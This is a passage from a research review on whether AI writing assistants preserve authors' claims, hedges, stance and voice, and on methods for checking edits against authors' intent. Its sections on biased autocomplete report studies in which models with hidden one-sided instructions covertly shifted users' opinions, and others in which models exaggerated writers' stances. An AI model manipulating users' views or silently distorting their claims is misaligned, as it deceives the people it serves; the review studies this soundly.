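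Counts also can't show whether the author minds the changes. The person who wrote about the break-up might feel that the new version no longer sounds like them, or be relieved that strangers can now follow it, and the counts would be the same either way. Researchers have to ask authors to rate the rewrites, because an author may dislike even a rewrite that scores as very similar in meaning.

### The case for wanted standardization

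Many people want the changes that van Nuenen measured. When someone writes in a second language, repeated words and simple sentences may reflect a limited vocabulary more than a personal style. A scientist who is precise and funny in Portuguese may be neither in English, and a model's standard English could be closer to how she wants to sound than an edit that preserves her draft's style.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed over two million biomedical papers to see where AI-assisted writing was spreading fastest. They estimated that the share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The increase was 10.2 percentage points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands, where people speak English much better on average. This pattern is what one would expect if language were a barrier,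 though the study doesn't show what the scientists asked for or whether they liked the results.

Writers also have reason to worry that readers will judge them by their English. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, cite earlier evidence that an author's command of English can influence human peer reviewers. In their own experiment, they rewrote 504 machine-learning papers in styles typical of native and non-native writers and had models review the versions. The styles had little effect on the reviews, but every version was grammatical, so the experiment doesn't show how models would treat a draft with errors.

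Similar pressures affect people who speak a dialect that others judge harshly. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans about AI writing tools. Many valued help sounding professional, especially in work emails. One said the tools could help people get past automated screening of job applications. Another said that after using Grammarly, "now you sound like an American person, or like a Caucasian person", though she made clear that she didn't equate the two.

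An assistant that insisted on keeping dialect in a job application would preserve the applicant's voice but hurt their chances of being hired. Perhaps employers should stop judging people by their dialect, but the applicant needs the job now. This is a strong argument against any rule that protects an author's usual style regardless of what the author asks for.

The same interviews show why standard prose shouldn't be the default either. Participants described feeling hurt and self-conscious when software underlined names and expressions they had spelled correctly. One said, "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". They wanted standard English for some purposes and their own English for others. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), another study of Black Americans' views, recommends letting people switch to African American English when they choose.

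A scientist who asks for more natural English also hasn't asked an editor to change her claims, for example by deleting "may". The experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues doesn't show that authors lose anything by keeping the hedges they already had. Its AI reviewers consistently preferred papers written in a more confident style, but the less confident versions contained about nine times as many hedges as the original papers.

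### Suggestions that moved Indian writers towards American styles

Standardization is harder to defend when the writer hasn't asked for it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some people in each country, chosen at random, wrote with autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The rest wrote without help.

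The average embedding similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group's style changed more, the researchers compared assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other. The suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' unassisted style (d = 0.22) more than they brought Americans' writing closer to Indians' (d = 0.12), though both effects are small. The statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though they came from only 118 people, which makes the results seem more certain than they are.

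A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time for the assisted emails, so those emails gave the program little evidence of the writer's country. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

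The texts give a better sense of what the Indian writers lost. One person who wrote about Diwali without help mentioned earthen lamps, cows and the worship of the goddess Laxmi. Another, writing with suggestions, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time of "happiness and warmth". An unassisted writer described chicken biryani made in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served with raita and lemon pickle, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". These were different people, so the comparison can't show what any of them would have written in the other condition. It also concerns drafting rather than editing, and an assistant that edits a finished paragraph at least starts with the details the writer included.

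### Whether the writer chose the change

The Indian writers accepted each suggestion by pressing a key, so in a narrow sense they chose the words. But they chose a few words at a time, and they were not told that the suggestions would make them sound more American. The job applicant who asks for standard English, by contrast, knows what she is asking for and why.

An Indian academic who asks an assistant for professional prose may not know which standard of English she will get. A researcher quoted in *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) argues that models rely on "dominant standard English, often mainstream American English". The academic may want professional Indian English, and an assistant that substitutes American phrasing has made a choice she didn't know was available.

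When the request is vague, there is a good case for changing less, because an author can usually ask for more edits, but restoring their own style after too many can be hard. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised model-written text to match their personal style, but the results were still closer to the model's style than to their own unassisted writing. An author who has kept the original draft can fix the problem more easily, but has to notice it first.

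This default works less well for second-language writers, who may not be able to tell which of their sentences still sound odd. A light edit could leave their prose grammatical but awkward, and they would have no reason to ask for more. An assistant could correct the errors, show the writer one sentence in both her own wording and more idiomatic English, and ask which she prefers for the rest.

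## What authors report about texts written or edited with a model

Several groups of researchers have asked writers what they think of texts written with a model's help. Writers who let a model write much of their text often notice that it doesn't sound like them, but many are satisfied with it anyway. Their satisfaction is hard to interpret, partly because a model's suggestions can change what a writer thinks.

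### Essays about money and happiness

Alongside their editing experiments, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked.

Of those 55, 28 made little use of the model's text. They said it had written less than 40% of their essay, and the researchers checked this against the transcripts. This group includes 12 people who refused to have the model write any of their essay. The other 27 were heavy users.

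Heavy users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than the control group rated theirs. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about half a standard deviation for creativity and 1.4 standard deviations for voice. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written alone. They also reported struggling about as much, so they don't seem to have accepted the loss of voice in exchange for an easier task.

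The groups are small enough that a difference of half a standard deviation would be missed about half the time, so heavy users could have been somewhat less satisfied without the survey showing it. Writers who said they were satisfied could also have meant only that the essay was good enough for a paid task of about 35 minutes. They did not rate any statement about whether the essay expressed their opinion, though they could comment on this in answer to an open question.

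GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been too.

The researchers randomized access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let the model write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. A properly randomized comparison would compare all 55 people with access to the 45 without it. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, which might not be distinguishable from chance in a study this small.

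Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model's essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions". That may be true, but before the task they asked participants about their attitudes to AI and writing habits, not their views on money and happiness. Without knowing those earlier views, nobody can tell whether a neutral essay misrepresented its author.

Like the study's finding on statistical arguments, the heavy users' results are mostly evidence about drafting, not editing.

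### Revising a model's draft to sound like oneself

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* tested how well people can edit a model's text to sound like their own writing. Participants chose six kinds of text in which their personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote two of these alone. For each of the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it to reflect their style.

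The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 81. They excluded anyone who didn't finish or who never edited a draft, so the results cover only people who made some effort to revise.

The researchers measured style with embeddings trained to recognize authors. The table shows the estimated similarity for texts in which participants considered style most important. A score of 1 would mean the embeddings matched perfectly.

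| Compared with | Model's draft | After the participant's edits |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's unassisted writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Other model-written texts | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The edits moved the drafts towards the participants' own style, but the results were still closer to the model's. Participants didn't seem to notice this gap. On average, they said their edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone, and their ratings of individual texts correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose editing a model's draft, 20 chose writing alone, and 3 chose using the draft as it was.

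Participants may have overlooked some features of the model's style. They removed 23% of its em dashes but rarely removed words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which they hardly ever used in their unassisted writing.

The measure could also reflect things the authors don't care about. One participant, who never put a space after a comma when writing alone, added to a draft two lines that also lacked those spaces and contained a misspelled word. This raised the draft's similarity to their own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the apparent typos, it fell to 0.70. By this measure, an assistant that fixed the participant's commas would make the text less like their own writing, even if they had asked only about the commas.

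The measure is also imprecise. Given one of a participant's unassisted texts and 81 candidates, it identified the same person's other text 45% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but not accurate enough to justify overruling an author who says a text sounds like her.

The edits show how much people's tastes differ. One person cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man", while another added "She will forever be a part of our lives". An assistant that removed every cliché would please the first writer but delete something the second chose to add.

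All these texts used invented details, and nobody sent them. Someone apologizing to a real friend might edit more carefully. The model also wrote the first drafts, whereas an author who asks for an edit starts with her own words.

### Which changes writers welcome

Authors can approve of an edited text without approving of every change in it. Röttger and colleagues asked the writers in their main experiment how acceptable they would find different effects of AI assistance. Making their writing clearer scored 80.8 on average and making it more informative 72.5, but making their political stance seem more extreme scored 35.0. Writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers perceived their emotions or their background, such as their education.

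Although the AI versions had all of these effects, including the unwelcome ones, writers who had a chance to edit the AI paragraph preferred it to their own 63% of the time. They weren't saving themselves any work, because they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half of these cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Writers may not have noticed the changes, or may have noticed them and decided the clearer prose was worth it. To find out, Röttger and colleagues repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed some of them warnings, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it. The researchers conclude that being unaware of the changes probably doesn't explain the preference.

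That conclusion seems too strong, because the researchers tested only general warnings. A writer who knows that models tend to exaggerate still has to find the sentence where the model exaggerated her claim. A note such as "I changed 'may matter' to 'matters'" would give her a specific change to accept or reject.

There is better evidence for a trade-off between preserving a writer's stance and producing text the writer prefers. When Röttger and colleagues selected AI paragraphs that stayed closer to the writer's stance, writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that trained its model only on which version users prefer could therefore end up with a model that exaggerates users' opinions, even though most users say they don't want that.

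Writers may also benefit from the exaggeration. In a later experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to the author of a paragraph. The amount they gave was tripled, and the author could return some of it. Readers gave 1.56 pence more for AI-written paragraphs than for human ones. The difference was 2.49 pence when the AI version had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer, and 0.58 pence when it had changed them little. But AI assistance changed impressions most when the original writing was weak, so some of the extra trust may be a response to better writing rather than to the distortion.

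### When a suggestion changes the author's opinion

Suppose the library committee member reads the smooth version of her paragraph and says, "Yes, that's what I think." She may have missed the changes, the new wording may express her view better than her draft did, or she may have changed her mind while reading it. In the last case, her answer is sincere, but it is poor evidence that the edit preserved what she meant in the draft.

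*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that this can happen with opinions on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

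People who saw a model's suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side the suggestions favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who saw suggestions favourable to social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The suggestions shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and accepted 11.5% of sentences whole, so most weren't just accepting suggestions to finish quickly. The effect on the posts was larger among people who wrote quickly, but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

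Few people noticed the bias. Even when the model's suggestions opposed their own view, only 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought the model had influenced their argument. Asking authors whether an assistant changed their mind is therefore unlikely to establish whether it did.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reports two later experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardized testing in schools. GPT-3.5 suggestions favouring testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with the control group. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they started writing had a weaker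 effect.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Those people chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group to begin with. Still, the result suggests that an edit may influence an author who rejects it.

The 2023 study hadn't measured people's opinions before they wrote, so in the second experiment the researchers recorded them weeks in advance. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position those suggestions favoured, and the control group didn't move. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards made no difference. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "nothing helped" of these attempts in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete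 doesn’t just change how you write*.

Interviews suggest one way this happens. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then replayed each session and asked them what they had been thinking. The suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what to say, so they spent much of their time judging the model's ideas instead of coming up with their own. They still felt in full control, because they could always edit the text. In logs from 1,291 sessions, people who saw a suggestion on a topic were more likely to cover that topic in their essay, even after the researchers accounted for text copied from the suggestions.

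This explanation also suggests that editing is less risky than autocomplete. The committee member has already decided that she opposes the plan and has written down why. The researchers also deliberately made their assistants argue for one side, which an ordinary editing assistant is not instructed to do. They measured opinions only shortly after the task, so the shifts may not last. None of these experiments tested whether people's opinions change when they read an edited version of their own finished draft. The effect is probably smaller than with autocomplete, but there is no good reason to assume it is zero.

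A change of mind is not always a problem, either. If a human editor asks the committee member, "Do you also reject the average hour?", she might drop her argument, but the editor would not have distorted it, because she would have considered the objection and answered it herself. A silent rewording gives her no objection to consider. Her approval therefore counts for more when she has seen exactly what changed, and still more if she stated her position before seeing the edit.

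### Why some texts become neutral and others more extreme

The neutral essays about money seem to conflict with the experiments in which models made moderate positions sound extreme. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini was one of the models that exaggerated moderate positions in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It recovered "agree" from its own arguments only 11% of the time.

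But the tasks were very different. Liu and colleagues gave the model a position to argue for, while the people writing about money could type whatever they liked, and someone who asks for "an essay on whether money leads to happiness" hasn't given the model a position. Developers also train assistants to present balanced views by default, so a neutral essay is a likely response. If the same person had asked for an essay arguing that money does lead to happiness, the model might well have overstated the case.

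Röttger and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The writers had to rate their agreement and give reasons before the model wrote anything, so the model always had some indication of their position. Readers found the AI versions more extreme on average.

Both shifts can happen in the same group of texts. Suppose 100 people writing alone produce 20 neutral texts, 60 moderate ones and 20 strong ones. With a model's help, they produce 34 neutral, 16 moderate and 50 strong. The number of neutral texts has risen by 70%. If a neutral text counts as 0, a moderate one as 1 and a strong one as 2, average extremity has also risen, from 1.0 to 1.16. The average alone doesn't show that the moderate texts have moved in both directions.

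Some of the disagreement may also come from how the researchers measured positions. GPT-4o sorted the money essays into only three groups, so it couldn't record whether the essays that took a side had become more extreme. It might also have labelled an essay neutral for discussing both sides, even if the essay reached a mild conclusion. Liu and colleagues' model readers sometimes mistook moderate positions for strong ones. Only Röttger and colleagues relied on human readers for their main results.

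A fair comparison would start by asking people for their position on a five-point scale a few weeks before they write. Everyone would then write a short draft alone. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of several kinds of help, instead of letting them choose:

- a light edit of the draft
- a general request to improve the draft
- a new essay generated from the question alone
- a new essay generated from the question and the person's stated position

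People who didn't know which texts involved a model would place every draft and final version on the same five-point scale. The researchers would report results separately for each starting position.

If missing instructions cause the neutral essays, these essays should be most common when the model sees only the question. If the neutral essays in the money study came mainly from people who had no strong opinion and chose to rely on the model, random assignment should remove most of the difference. The two editing conditions would show what happens to an author who already has a draft, which neither the money study nor the experiment with assigned positions can show.

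## Measuring preservation against the author's intent

Asking authors about every edit is slow, so researchers usually have a program or another model compare the edited text with the draft. Each method misses some changes an author would care about, and researchers have checked very few of these methods against authors' judgments.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What it compares | A change it can miss |
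|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | The words inserted, deleted or replaced | One deleted word that strengthens a claim |
| Embedding similarity | Overall content and wording | A lost hedge or a lost voice |
| Entailment check | Whether one claim follows from another | A change of voice |
| Stance classifier | The position for or against | A replaced reason |
| Hedge count | Words on a list, such as "may" | A hedge moved to a different claim |
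| Authorship recognition | Habits of style | A reversed claim in the author's usual style |
| Model judge | Whatever the prompt asks about | A small change inside a fluent rewrite |

Edit distance is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Deleting "may" from "Weekday mornings may matter more to people whose homes are cold" removes the uncertainty but counts as one edit, the same as the harmless change from "may" to "might". Rewording the sentence as "For people with cold homes, weekday mornings may matter more" takes 11 edits, though the claim hardly changes.

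Edit distance is more useful for checking whether an assistant kept to the requested scope. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) had models improve the same parts of an abstract that a human writer had revised. The models often changed other sentences too, even when told to keep to the writer's scope. Such changes are hard to spot by eye, especially in long texts, but a program can list them all.

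Embedding similarity can be high even after a heavy rewrite. Van Nuenen found that personal stories and their rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites mainly changed style rather than content. They lost much of their authors' style, so a score of 0.85 doesn't show that an author would recognize the text as her own. Belem and colleagues found that similarity stayed high when models rewrote radiology reports several times in a row, even though the certainty expressed in the reports had changed.

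*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) reports a similar result for BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other. Texts paraphrased by a model scored 0.85 against human-corrected versions, and texts with only their grammar corrected scored 0.92. Yet a program could identify the writer's native language in 65% of the corrected texts and only 29% of the paraphrased ones.

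Hedge counts depend on a list of words. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "may", "might", "perhaps" and "probably". A count using this list would catch "probably" and "may" in the library paragraph but miss "I can't prove this" and "only six weeks". It would also include the "may" in "members may borrow six books", which gives permission. In a pilot by Kwon, a model changed "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation", and an automatic scorer recorded this as a lost hedge although the new wording still expressed doubt.

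A stance classifier would probably give similar scores to the committee member's paragraph and to one that opposed the plan for the sake of pensioners. An authorship program might detect her style in a version that supported the plan. Human readers aren't a very reliable check on style either. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), 24 people chose which of two rewrites sounded more like the original writer. Their agreement was only 0.10 or 0.30, depending on the correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

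Model judges are the most flexible measure, but their accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Without a checklist, Kaliutau's four judges wrongly approved broad rewrites that contained a planted change, from 18 of 78 for the best judge to 61 of 77 for the worst. With a checklist that mentioned qualifications, frequency, scope and causes, three of the judges wrongly approved at most one each, and the fourth approved 19 of 80.

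A checklist can also make a judge too strict. One judge using a checklist rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading differed from the original. Kaliutau didn't test how often the judges would reject a full rewrite that preserved the meaning. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) found a related problem in measures of peer-review quality that rely on model judges. After a model reworded a review without changing its content, 23 of these measures gave significantly different scores, and only six met the researchers' standard for robustness.

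### Checking a claim in both directions

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Weekday mornings matter more to people whose homes are cold" entails "Weekday mornings may matter more to people whose homes are cold," but the second doesn't entail the first. An editor or a program can therefore classify a change by checking entailment in both directions.

| Does the old claim entail the new one? | Does the new claim entail the old one? | What happened |
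|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The claim is the same |
| No | Yes | The edit strengthened it |
| Yes | No | The edit weakened it or left part of it out |
| No | No | The edit replaced it or changed it in both directions |

This is a more formal version of Kaliutau's test for strengthened claims. Deleting "may" gives the second row, and changing "people whose homes are cold" to "some people" gives the third.

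It makes sense to check a shortened text in two steps, first whether the draft supports everything in it, and then whether it still entails each claim the author wants to keep. Many programs that check summaries do only the first step, so an empty summary would pass. Requiring the shortened text to entail the whole original would fail every version that left anything out, including the good 40-word version of the library paragraph.

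Models don't reliably do such checks on hedged claims. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences between sentences with words such as "might" and "probably". Most tended to favour one answer, either "yes" or "no", whatever the type of inference. A model that favours "yes" would approve the inference in both directions, so the check would show no change.

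Automatic measures of factual consistency can also react to edits that don't change the facts. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six common measures on summaries edited in seven ways that preserved the facts. Some measures were stable, while others were very sensitive to wording.

### What happens when a model checks the rewritten claim

Another approach tests whether a rewrite changes what somebody would conclude from the evidence. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 open models claims from scientific papers, each with an image of a table or figure, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. The study paired every claim with supporting evidence and with an altered version of that evidence that refuted the claim. A different model then rewrote the claims, for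 example to correct grammar or to sound more cautious.

Each verifying model answered ten times, and the researchers used the share of "support" answers as its probability of support. Grammar corrections had little effect. Cautious rewrites raised the average probability of support in all 11 models, by 2 to 6 percentage points when the evidence supported the claim and by 2 to 9 points when the evidence refuted it.

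Accuracy mostly stayed the same, because the models usually assigned one answer such a high probability that a small shift didn't change the verdict. Comparing only the final verdicts would therefore have missed most of the effect. A few shifts were large. When a rewrite changed "indicated" to "suggested" in a claim about bacteria, along with some other wording, one model's probability of support rose from 0 to 0.9.

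Some of the shift may be correct, since "roughly 30%" is easier to support than "30%". To separate meaning from style, Wu and colleagues removed the rewrites that placed a hedge just before a number or comparison, and the shifts remained. Four researchers on the team also judged a sample of the remaining cautious rewrites and found that 78% preserved the meaning. But their guidelines treated changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as only a shift in tone, and an author who had written "consistently" after ten successful experiments would probably say that the edit changed the meaning.

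The four judges also applied the guidelines very differently. One found a change of meaning in 4.7% of all the rewrites they judged, and another in 32.7%. A study that reports only the average human judgment can hide this disagreement, and the average may not match what the author thinks.

### Measures compared with authors' own judgments

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) found no single best measure of how faithful a summary is. The method that came closest to human ratings varied by study, with model judges, embeddings and question answering each doing best in some. Most of those ratings come from people who didn't write the source text, so they don't show whether the author would consider the summary faithful.

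In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to rate summaries of their own unpublished stories on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarized the 25 stories. The table shows how closely several automatic measures tracked the writers' ratings of whether a summary misrepresented the story.

| Measure | Correlation with the writers' ratings |
|---|---|
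| GPT-4 as judge | 0.37 |
| UniEval, a trained scoring model | 0.32 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 |
| MiniCheck, a fact-checking model | 0.20 |
| Claude 2.1 as judge | 0.05 |
| AlignScore, a model that checks consistency with a source | −0.04 |

Even the best correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the writers' ratings. Claude gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%. These models are from 2023, and summarizing a story with subtext is much harder than polishing a paragraph, so current models may judge edits better. The study still shows that a measure can agree well with other people's ratings but poorly with the author's.

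Outside readers can misjudge authors too. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 Americans label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Other people and five models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the original labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models did better than people overall, and people who shared the author's age group, gender and race did better than people who were less similar.

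The models also agreed with each other more than the human readers did, though they were often wrong about the author. Agreement between model judges is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right about what an author meant. Emotions are presumably harder to infer than a plainly stated claim, so these figures are a poor guide to how well readers would judge a hedge.

The closest comparison for style comes from *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, which found a weak correlation between authors' ratings and a recognition program's scores. The program had only two unassisted texts by each author for comparison, both written for different tasks, so it may have underestimated how well the edited texts matched the author's style. The researchers also worry that a tool built on such scores could end up defining for people what it means to sound like themselves.

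No study seems to have compared any of these measures with authors' judgments of whether an edit kept their claims at the same strength.

### A protocol that starts with the author

A better test would record what the author wants before anyone edits the text. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) does something similar for scientific manuscripts by labeling every sentence in advance. If an edit changes the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80, sentences that call it "medium-scale" also need to change, and unrelated sentences should stay as they are. The benchmark counts damage to these protected sentences separately. But the manuscripts are synthetic, and the program that generated them also produced the labels, so the labels don't record what any author wanted.

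With real authors, the steps would be:

1. The author writes a text for a real purpose, then states in a sentence or two what it should say and do.
2. Researchers divide the text into units, such as a claim with its hedge, a reason, or a phrase that carries the author's voice. The author corrects the division where it seems wrong.
3. Before seeing any edit, the author marks each unit as "must keep", "may cut" or "wants changed". For each change, she adds a note on what she wants.
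4. The author types a request in her own words, and the model edits the text without seeing the marks.
5. The author judges whether each must-keep unit survives at the same strength, is stronger or weaker, is missing, or has a replacement. Blind readers, who don't know the marks or who made the edit, judge the same units.
6. The readers list every claim in the new text that has no source in the draft, and the author says which of these additions she accepts.

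The author has to mark her text before she sees the model's version, because its wording can influence what she thinks she meant. The table shows how this could work for the two 40-word versions of the library paragraph if the committee member marked four units as essential.

| Unit | Her mark | Version that keeps her case | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| She opposes the plan | Must keep | Same strength | Weaker |
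| Weekday mornings may matter more to people in cold homes | Must keep | Same strength | Stronger, and about a different group |
| She has only six weeks of counts | Must keep | Same strength | Replaced |
| The emptiest hour is the fair test | Must keep | Same strength | Missing |
| The chair is probably right about visitor numbers | May cut | Weaker | Stronger |
| Four people by the radiator | May cut | Missing | Missing |

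The first version preserves all four essential units, while the smooth version preserves none. The smooth version also adds at least one idea, the wish that everyone should feel welcome. Researchers should also record that it turned the chair's forecast into a fact, because an editor who is allowed to cut a unit still shouldn't distort it.

Researchers should report the preservation rate together with the share of wanted changes that the model made. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect preservation score by returning the draft untouched. Kruthof tested for this problem with simple programs that returned the original text, returned nothing, or inserted hedges without making real changes. An editing test should include the same programs.

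An author may also mark more units as essential than the word limit allows. If those units need at least 60 words and she asks for 40, the model has to leave some out. If she ranks the units, evaluators can check whether the model dropped the least important ones first.

The researchers could then run the edit again with the author's marks in the prompt. If the model preserves 60% of the essential units without the marks and 95% with them, most of its failures come from lacking information about what she cares about, and asking her would help. If it preserves 60% both times, the failures come from how it edits. Running the same comparison with human editors would show how much anyone could infer from the draft alone.

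To check the judges, researchers could mix in an unedited copy of the draft and a copy with one planted change. A judge who reports several losses in the unedited copy is too strict or isn't paying attention.

### Checking a model judge

People can't judge every edit a company wants to test, so a model judge will probably do most of the work. Researchers can first compare its verdicts with an author's. Suppose an author and a judge both assess 100 must-keep units:

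| | Author: preserved | Author: lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: preserved | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Judge: lost | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Here "lost" includes units that changed in strength. The author and the judge agree on 87 of the 100 units, but a judge that approved everything without reading it would still agree with this author on 80.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

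kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The author calls 80% of the units preserved and the judge calls 85% preserved. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "preserved" in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases and "lost" in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 71%. Observed agreement is 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.55. A judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0.

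Kappa still doesn't show which errors the judge makes. This judge misses 9 of the 20 losses (45%) and wrongly fails 4 of the 80 preserved units (5%). An author would usually care more about the missed losses. Because the sample has only 20 losses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.82 for the same table. It can differ a lot from kappa when most verdicts are the same. Wu and colleagues' raters agreed on 79% of the claims that two of them had judged, which gave a kappa of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.71. The researchers prefer AC1 because most of the labels were "preserved". That is a reasonable defence of the raters, but a judge can have a high AC1 and still miss nearly half of the losses. Researchers should report the whole table so readers can calculate the error rates they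 care about.

How researchers choose the units also matters. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a model judge decided whether a predicted edit request would lead to the same edit as the user's real request. The judge and a human annotator agreed on 93 of 100 cases, with a kappa of 0.86. The researchers chose 50 cases that the judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, which is a good way to find enough wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

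But such a sample can make a judge seem to miss fewer losses than it does. If researchers took 50 passes and 50 failures from the judge in the library-style example, about 5 of the passes and 13 of the failures would be wrong. The sample would contain about 42 real losses, and the judge would have missed 13% of them, although its true miss rate is 45%. To get the right figure, the researchers would have to weight the cases by how often the judge normally passes and fails a unit.

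Researchers who know the judge's error rates can also correct its total. This judge detects 55% of real losses and wrongly marks 5% of preserved units as lost. If it marks 25% of the units in a new set of edits as lost, the true figure would be (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05), or 40%.

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new edits as on the edits used to check it, and researchers can't assume that it does. Kaliutau's judges missed more changes in broad rewrites than in bare edits. When Kwon checked a model judge against 50 hand labels, the judge disagreed with the hand labels on 1 of 26 items from labelled fields but on 6 of 24 items from bracketed asides. Researchers therefore need to check a judge on shortened texts by many authors before using it on such texts, even if it passed a check on light edits.

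### When the author's word is not final

Authors don't always know exactly what they mean. One writer in Subbiah and colleagues' study praised a summary because "it did analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done!" The summary can't have preserved an interpretation the writer had never formed, even if the writer was happy to adopt it. Authors should be able to mark a unit "not sure", and researchers should report those units separately.

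Having authors mark the same draft again a week later would also help. If an author changes her mind about 10 of 100 units without seeing an edit, a judge that disagrees with her about 10 units may be doing as well as anyone could. Researchers could show the edit to half of the authors before the second marking and compare the two groups to find out how much seeing the edit changes authors' minds.

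If the committee member reads the smooth version and decides she would rather ask her colleagues to "weigh both needs", researchers should record both that the edit lost her original position and that she accepted the new one. Without a record of the loss, an edit that persuaded her would count as faithful. Her approval also belongs in the record because it shows what she now wants to submit.

Authors can also miss changes, or find changes that aren't there. Kwon read the 50 stored notes by hand and disagreed with the model judge on seven of them. In five of these, Kwon had marked a claim as absent although its content was still there, usually in a dense list that was easy to misread. When an author and the blind readers disagree about a unit, researchers can show the author the old and new sentences side by side and ask again. They should keep both answers, because the first shows what the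 author would have overlooked in ordinary use.

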